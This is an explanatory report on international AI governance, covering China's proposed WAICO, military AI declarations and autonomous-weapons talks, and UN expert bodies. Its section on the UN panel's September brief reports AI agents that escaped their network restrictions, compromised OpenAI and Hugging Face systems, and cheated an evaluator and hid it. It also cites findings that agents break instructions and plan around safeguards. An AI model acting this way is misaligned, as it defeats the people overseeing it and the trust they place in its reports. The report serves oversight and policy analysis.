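None of these functions involves examining a model, visiting a data centre or investigating a member. One of the organisation's four stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but none of its functions would let it find out what risks a particular system poses. Of the six tasks an international body could have, WAICO would take on sharing benefits, convening states and some work on standards. It would not verify or enforce, so it is not a supervisory body.

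WAICO's job is to "align and coordinate" its members' rules, so it seems unlikely to produce binding rules without a further treaty, although Magliveras suggests it might one day. Even if it did, another body would have to check whether members obeyed them.

A Council of all the members will make the organisation's decisions, supported by a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must be present, and the Council tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could carry a decision, so China has no formal veto. Members pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may adjust the scale for a country's level of development. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort the organisation's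 purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify and that work on setting up the organisation would continue.

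Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree. The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November as the effective date of both the decree and the agreement. The date for the agreement may be a mix-up, because the agreement needs a third ratification to take effect and it is unclear whether there has been one.

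The organisation's members held a first summit in Beijing, which Tehran Times covers in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. At the summit, Iran asked for a department on AI ethics and for affordable access to models and computing power. An Iranian diplomat also condemned the military use of AI, which is outside the organisation's mandate.

### The case that it gives poorer countries a voice

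Most countries have had little part in deciding how the world handles AI. Kenya was the only African founder of the network of testing institutes, whereas WAICO has 13 African signatories, including Kenya, and each can vote on the organisation's programme. Guterres argued in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

China has also promised practical help. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI* lists 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and AI centres shared with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. China also says it will enable 30 countries to use an AI system for weather warnings. These promises are specific enough to check in a few years. They are also modest, since the training places come to 1,000 a year for the whole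 developing world. The promises are China's own, so they could have gone ahead without a new organisation.

Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and this may matter more than the training. A ministry in Lusaka or Vientiane can use such a model without a foreign company's permission and adapt it to local languages, though it still needs chips to run it.

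*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. It also argues that treating AI as a contest makes states less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. The second point is stronger, because an inspection scheme would need Chinese consent, and a government under technological sanctions has less reason to give it. One reply to the first is that controls can slow a rival without stopping it. The study's contributors also include several Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, which would gain if the controls ended.

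### The case that it serves China's influence

Some of the evidence for this reading comes from Chinese officials. In November 2023, weeks after Xi's speech, Gao Lin, a director in China's cyberspace administration, proposed using the initiative as a guide for developing standards and promoting it in China's international exchanges, according to SESEC. Standards can determine which products are easy to sell, and Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of China's approach would lower barriers for Chinese companies exporting AI and raise costs for American ones. They write from the standpoint of American competitiveness, but the mechanism is plausible whoever benefits, because a country that writes its rules around one supplier's methods makes it harder for other suppliers to sell there.

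Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees China's ambition shifting from building infrastructure and setting technical standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions that govern AI. WAICO fits that description. China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify it. By SESEC's account, most of the other members have limited technology of their own. Since WAICO matches demand with supply, China will provide much of the supply and would not need a veto to get its way.

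Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that training, models, standards and infrastructure from one source could leave poorer countries dependent on China. A government can replace an open-weight model fairly cheaply, but data centres built with Chinese equipment, staff trained on it and rules written for it would be much harder to replace. This is still a forecast, because WAICO has not yet adopted any standards to examine.

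China's own conduct may be the better test of its commitment to the "equal rights" in its 2023 initiative. Asia Society notes reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models. Such restrictions would be hard to reconcile with equal rights and would suggest that China objects to export controls mainly when it is the target.

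In October 2026 China asked the European Commission to join the organisation, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and in November its ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The European Union had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI. China risked little by inviting them, since it could expect both to decline. But if they joined, the voting rules would let a large group of Western members block any decision they disliked, giving them more say over Chinese-backed standards than they have from outside.

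## The 2023 declaration on military AI and human control of weapons

China's initiative mentions military AI only briefly. The United States had already devoted a separate text to the subject, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published on 16 February 2023. No other country publicly endorsed that version. The United States then revised it in negotiation with other governments, removing its only clause on nuclear weapons. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new version.

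### From the February version to the November one

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve guidelines in the February version of the declaration. One was that states should keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the November version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. None of its ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them.

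Other passages changed too.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to a decision on their use | No mention |
| Care by personnel | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Switching off | States should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Deactivation is one example of an "appropriate safeguard" |
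| Records of how a system was built | Auditable | Transparent to a state's own defence personnel, and auditable by them |
| Over-trust in machines | No mention | Training should reduce "automation bias" |
| Exports | A subject for further talks | No mention |

The two additions are improvements, but the losses matter more for human control. The November text dropped "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the Pentagon's formula for autonomous weapons and was the closest the February text came to saying that people should decide on the use of force. It also made the off switch an option rather than a design requirement. A drone that nobody could recall fell short of the February guideline, but under the November wording its owner could argue that some other safeguard was enough.

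Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Jenks, a US Army legal adviser, partly defend the looser wording. They argue that a safeguard should match the harm a failure could do, and the measure applies to every military use of AI, including payroll software. They also point out that a machine can be the better safeguard. For example, automatic systems that destroy off-course space rockets react much faster than a person watching a screen. That is a good reason to vary the requirement, but the drafters could have kept it for weapons.

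### What the endorsers agreed to do

The declaration's opening paragraph places military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". An officer should therefore be accountable for what a system does, but need not approve each attack or even know of it beforehand.

Under the second measure, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use AI in line with international law. Steene and Jenks mention training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations as other possible steps. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences, but the commentary notes that this measure does not cover their use.

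The declaration says testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" and continue for as long as a system is in service. If a system goes on learning after deployment, its owners should check that it has not lost critical safety features. They should also give each system a well-defined purpose. Testers cannot conclude much about a system that might do anything. But the declaration sets no acceptable failure rate, and each state tests its own systems.

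Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on auditing does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment understand or audit its systems. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each decides what is appropriate. The remaining safeguards are a developer review, in which the armed forces examine themselves, and operator control where a state chooses to provide it. Only the nuclear clause had come close to reserving a particular decision for a person.

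The declaration had 47 endorsers by 22 November 2023 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024, when the State Department held a first meeting on putting it into practice. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records 161 participants from 60 countries and plans for three working groups. China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined.

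Public signs of activity since that meeting are scarce, and American policy has been moving away from the ideas behind the declaration. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which was the model for the declaration's measure on senior oversight. The new version had still not appeared in late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post. Until it appears, the other endorsers cannot tell how far the United States, which wrote the declaration, still follows it.

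### Who signed at the REAIM summits

The Bridgetown summit on AI excludes military uses. Governments discuss those at a separate series of meetings, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. The US State Department presented its declaration there.

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) reports that 57 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at The Hague. The hosts had not invited Russia, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. The endorsers agreed to continue the discussion and invited states to write national strategies, so a government gave up very little by joining.

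The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that urged states to keep human control over nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it. China attended but refused to sign, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a set of 20 principles at the summit, while the United States and China declined, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception wide enough to cover almost anything a defence ministry wants to withhold. Delegates told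 Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate, which suggests that the wording was not the main obstacle.

More countries signed later. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, most of them European. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among them. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, doubts the summit series has a clear future and thinks any further summit would have to do more than produce another document.

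### What "meaningful human control" would require

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

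Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, used the phrase in the title of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the November talks. States have never agreed on what the phrase means.

Drones in Ukraine show how hard it is to say when a human has control of a weapon. A pilot flies the drone towards a target, and on some models software takes over for the last stretch. One could say that the pilot has control because the pilot chose the target, or that control ends when the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Suppose instead that a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds within ten kilometres over the next six hours. The commander has still made a decision, but does not know what the drone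 will hit or who will be nearby.

Disagreement about why human control matters makes it difficult to draw a line. The United States has argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. That law requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. American officials add that AI could help armies obey the law by making attacks more precise. On this view, human control is worth having when it helps a force comply with the law, and if a machine complied better than a soldier, that would be a reason for less human control.

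The Red Cross rejects that reasoning. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR, in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Hinds also argued that a court cannot hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

The second argument is less decisive than it sounds, because the commander who sent the weapon can still be held accountable, and the American declaration relies on that. But it is hard to blame commanders for an attack they could not have foreseen. Accountability therefore depends a good deal on whether a weapon behaves predictably, which is why predictability became one of the main points in dispute in Geneva.

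### The proposed ban and the General Assembly's vote

The Secretary-General and the Red Cross have both asked for a ban on only some autonomous weapons. In July 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit weapons that work "without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Read literally, the first "and" means the ban would apply only to weapons that fail both tests.

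The Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. It also wants the weapons to behave predictably and to attack only clearly defined military objectives, according to Playtech's *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa*, a Romanian article that draws on the Guardian. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could probably stay legal under these rules, but one that seeks out soldiers to attack could not.

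On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China, Israel, Iran and Turkey were among those that abstained (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). A year later, 166 states voted for a follow-up resolution (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*).

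The size of the majority is a poor measure of support for a treaty. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), members asked Guterres to collect governments' views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to write a report. They prohibited nothing, so the United States could vote yes while opposing a binding agreement. A better measure is the number of states that have asked for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 in September 2026. Seventy of them were parties to the weapons convention. That is a majority of the convention's parties, but they do not make decisions by majority vote.

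### How the Geneva talks reached 2028

A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. It finished on 5 September. Its report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. The campaign group Human Rights Watch considers this enough to start negotiations.

They also say that Russia, the United States and some others had references to predictability, reliability and ethics removed, along with those to the design and development of weapons. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Tan, a requirement that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike was also removed on the last day. The Russian and American delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The review requirement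 was probably the greatest loss, because it would have made "human control" a specific step that someone either takes or skips.

The convention's parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States suggested five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

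Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed between drafts. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, and that night it proposed an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the parties were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, also reports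 two more years of discussion, until 2028, and no commitment to binding rules.

Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another Romanian article based on the Guardian. The American delegation noted that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in Shenzhen that week. China and Iran, which had abstained in 2023, said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. The article lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law but also counts European states in general among those willing to accept a protocol, so it leaves the three countries' position unclear.

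Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though one that people could see as half full or half empty. In its favour, Russia and the United States are still taking part, and rules without them would leave out two of the most important armies. But either country can do in 2028 what Russia did in 2026, and autonomous weapons are cheap enough to spread in the meantime. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups and even individuals could buy or build some of them.

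Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on real prohibitions much sooner, but the main effect on states that stayed out would be embarrassment.

### The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had said this together. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The readout also refers to developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is close to the wording of China's 2023 initiative.

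The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the clause that the United States had put forward in February 2023, like a 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, covered every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision. A leader decides on the basis of what other people and machines report. Another RSIS (2026) commentary lists what nuclear command systems do, including monitoring the situation, planning, supporting decisions and carrying out orders. Under the Lima wording, AI could do a great deal of that work. It could interpret the radar data, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, provided that a person gave the order. That person would be in much the same position as the energy minister in the hypothetical case at the start, who has four minutes to sign.

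The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) cited the Lima statement and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, although the Assembly can only make recommendations.

### Why they could agree on this, and whether anyone can check

Neither government seems to have given anything up. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters after the meeting that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and presented the statement as a basic principle the two countries could build on (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Leaders also have a personal reason to accept it, since few would want a machine to take over their greatest power. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security policy group, finds that the nuclear states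 seem to agree implicitly that a machine should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons alone, although not all of them have said so openly.

Armies have a strong incentive to let drones attack without human control. A drone that finds its own target still works when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can launch many of them. An army that required a human decision for each attack might lose to one that did not. A nuclear-armed state gains far less from removing its leader from the decision to launch, and a false alarm could then start a war that destroys both it and its enemy.

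The setting probably also helped, because two presidents could leave aside the objection from non-nuclear states that had led to the clause's removal from the American declaration. Two months earlier, China had refused to sign the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar line. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese when a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position. China may have objected more to the forum or the rest of the document than to the principle.

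At present nobody can check that either country is keeping its word. The two presidents created no procedure for this, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that the next administration would carry out the agreement. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether software in a command bunker can start a launch. An inspector would need to see the launch procedures and the code, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets and which an adversary could use to plan an attack. The findings of even an honest inspection would be out of date after the next software update.

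More modest checks are conceivable. The General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish their policies on human control and voluntarily describe how they carry them out. Two governments could also show each other a physical step in a launch that no program can perform, such as officers turning keys. That would give some evidence that a machine could not launch by itself, but it would not show how good the information given to those officers or their president was, or how long they had to question it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* warns that this time is shrinking as new technologies shorten the warning of an attack.

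## The United Nations: a proposed agency, then a scientific panel

The UN handles civilian AI separately from the weapons talks in Geneva. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of an AI agency like the IAEA. Governments have instead given the UN a panel of 40 experts and an annual conference of up to two days, neither of which can inspect companies or set rules.

### Guterres's proposal of 2023

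In June 2023 Guterres told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and that its designers were ringing them loudest. TRT World reported that he would be "favourable" to an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". A month earlier OpenAI had suggested that such a body could restrict the deployment of models, check that companies met safety standards and track their use of computing power. Guterres called the idea "very interesting" but said that "only member states can create it".

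That caveat explains much of what followed, because a Secretary-General can make a proposal and appoint people to study it but cannot commit governments to a treaty or send inspectors into their territory.

In July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear sites, the aviation body agrees standards that national authorities apply, and the IPCC summarises research. A government could therefore back Guterres without accepting inspections. But he wanted the new body to run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which goes well beyond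 summarising research.

Guterres also told the Council that AI would be difficult to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace", unlike nuclear material, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. These obstacles would especially hinder an inspectorate, which would have to find the software and then gain access to it from the company that owned it.

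### Why the advisory body did not recommend an agency

Guterres passed the question to a group of outside experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he convened for a year from 26 October 2023. Under its terms of reference, it could make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of a new agency. In an interim report that December, the experts set out principles for governing AI and advised governments to work out which functions they needed before choosing an institution to copy.

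The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its conclusions in *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. The body's 39 members came from 33 countries, served in a personal capacity and did not each have to endorse every point. The report said that nobody understood AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", but it did not recommend an agency.

They gave two main reasons. Their consultations had convinced them that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". They also found that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization". The experts had limited themselves to what the UN could achieve within a year, which largely ruled out a treaty. They also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy, because states control much of the material and equipment for a bomb,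 while companies hold much of what matters in AI.

Nobody seems to have disputed that governments lacked the appetite in 2024. The other reason is weaker, because the experts partly answered it. They warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". A treaty with inspectors would take years to negotiate, so by their reasoning governments would have to start before the danger was obvious.

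The experts therefore listed developments that could justify reopening the question:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said the systems of 2024 did not show

An agency created at that point could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were keeping their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. This list of functions is fuller than those in most later calls for a supervisory body. But the experts did not say how to measure "uncontrollable". They suggested that a scientific panel keep watch, and left it to member states to decide whether to start formal talks.

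In the meantime they made seven recommendations for the UN: an independent scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills in poorer countries, a global fund for AI, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the Secretariat to coordinate the rest.

*Governing AI for Humanity* based its best argument for using the UN on a count of which countries had joined seven non-UN AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention. Seven countries, all rich democracies, had joined every one, and 118 had joined none.

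### Human oversight in the texts of 2024

The General Assembly had meanwhile adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, adopted on 21 March 2024. It encourages governments to promote human oversight, for example by having people review automated decisions, and to offer redress to those harmed by such decisions. These measures would help someone whose benefit application a computer had refused, but they have little to do with whether a developer can stop a model.

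China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which followed on 1 July and deals with help for developing countries. The two rivals each brought a text to the Assembly and let the other's pass, but neither text limited what their companies could build.

On 22 September 2024, three days after the experts reported, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and promised to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law.

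The Compact's word for oversight, "robust", is stronger than the Bletchley Declaration's "appropriate", but the Compact does not specify who should oversee whom or whether the overseer could stop anything. Like the Assembly's resolutions, it does not legally bind governments.

### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

Governments took another eleven months to agree on the details. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The document creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it excludes military uses from the work of both.

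The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, none may work for the UN, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they write a report synthesising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what is likely to happen but not what to do about it. The Panel can also publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses.

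The Panel's main limit is that it works from "existing research". The Assembly gave it no laboratory and no right to demand a company's test results or question its engineers, so the Panel will probably never see a finding that a developer keeps secret.

The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days a year. The Panel presents its report there, and two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. Its subjects include "robust human oversight", open-source software, human rights and help for poorer countries. The advisory body had wanted governments to report serious AI incidents voluntarily at the meeting, but the resolution does not mention incidents.

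The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, have the slightly larger task of consulting governments and trying to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue on their present terms.

Funding is limited. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. The Panel's first report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

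### The vote on the Panel's members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres drew up a list of 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups, and the Assembly considered it on 12 February 2026.

The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's record of the meeting. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions,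 including a state-owned bank.

China voted with the majority and asked the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Britain wanted the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The American objection was odd because the Panel cannot regulate anything and the Assembly had created it without a vote six months earlier. If Washington regards a yearly summary of research as overreach, it is unlikely to accept a stronger body with powers of inspection. The majority was also less complete than it looks, since 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part in the vote.

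On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel published its first report, which it called preliminary, in early July 2026, four months after its members first met. It plans a fuller one for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

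The report is blunter about control than most of what governments have signed. The Panel warned that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also found growing evidence of agents that already violate instructions. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* adds estimates of the industry's concentration, with the United States holding 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent.

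Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told them that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He was asking for reserved decisions, which protect nobody if the judge or doctor has no real basis for refusing the machine's advice, like the energy minister in the hypothetical case.

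His other proposals were mostly about the effects of AI. The UN's account of the meeting describes a pledge under which companies would test systems for child safety before children use them, with independent oversight. Guterres also asked companies to publish how much carbon, water and land their systems use, and announced that more than 20 countries had backed a network for building AI skills. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also launched a Global Fund for AI. The network and the fund revive two of the advisory body's recommendations. Like the child-safety pledge, they depend on governments and companies volunteering.

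### The September brief on losing control

The Panel's next publication, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was about events between May and July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work got past the restrictions on their network access. The agents communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Panel, no human directed the individual steps.

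The Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief defines loss of control over an autonomous system as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down the system. This is the clearest definition in any UN text on civilian AI so far, and it describes a failure of operator control.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release accompanying the brief, gives two explanations of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would fix the first problem but might not hold against an agent that understands the safeguards and plans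 around them.

The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. It also noted that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is an argument for sharing incident reports internationally, but the Panel's mandate allowed it to present the practices of aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity only as options.

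The brief bears directly on the first item in the advisory body's 2024 list, the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain. An official panel of scientists has now written that people cannot be sure of controlling today's agents, which looks close to that description. But OpenAI stopped the activity, so a government that opposed an agency could reply that the systems had proved controllable, and nobody has the job of settling the question.

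The same day, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres welcomed both the brief and Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier models, and repeated the two countries' request that member states explore an international institution. After three years of panels and dialogues, he had returned to something like his original idea, which member states would still have to create.

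### How the Panel differs from the climate panel

The advisory body had cited the IPCC as a precedent, and diplomats often describe the Panel as the AI equivalent of the IPCC. Like the Panel, the IPCC reviews published research, but governments are much more involved in its work.

| | Scientific Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The Panel, within the Assembly's mandate | Governments help to define them |
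| Approval of the text | The Panel's members | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| Time for a main report | One year | Six to seven years |
| Rules of procedure | The Panel writes its own | Member governments decide them |
| Power over states and companies | None | None |

This choice was deliberate but contested. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts that they wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left the Panel to write its own.

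The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes, change wording by a two-thirds majority and approve the final report. The Assembly did not adopt it, and the UN states that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

The Panel can publish quickly because governments don't have to approve each line of its reports. Its assessment of the OpenAI incident appeared about two months after the events. Line-by-line approval might have taken much longer, and the United States or China could have removed anything awkward for its own companies. AI models change every few months, so a report that took six years would be out of date when it appeared.

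Government approval also has a benefit, though, because ministers who have accepted a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. The IPCC's findings also go to negotiators working on climate agreements, whereas the Panel's go to a Dialogue that negotiates almost nothing. The IPCC therefore has a better route to influence, although it has as little formal power as the Panel.

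A panel that is independent of governments may still depend on companies or donors. Oweke notes that four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the first report named its donors without giving amounts or conditions and did not publish the members' individual declarations of interest. They also think it smoothed over disagreements that 40 experts must have had. They make clear that none of this is evidence of capture, and publishing the missing details would take little effort.

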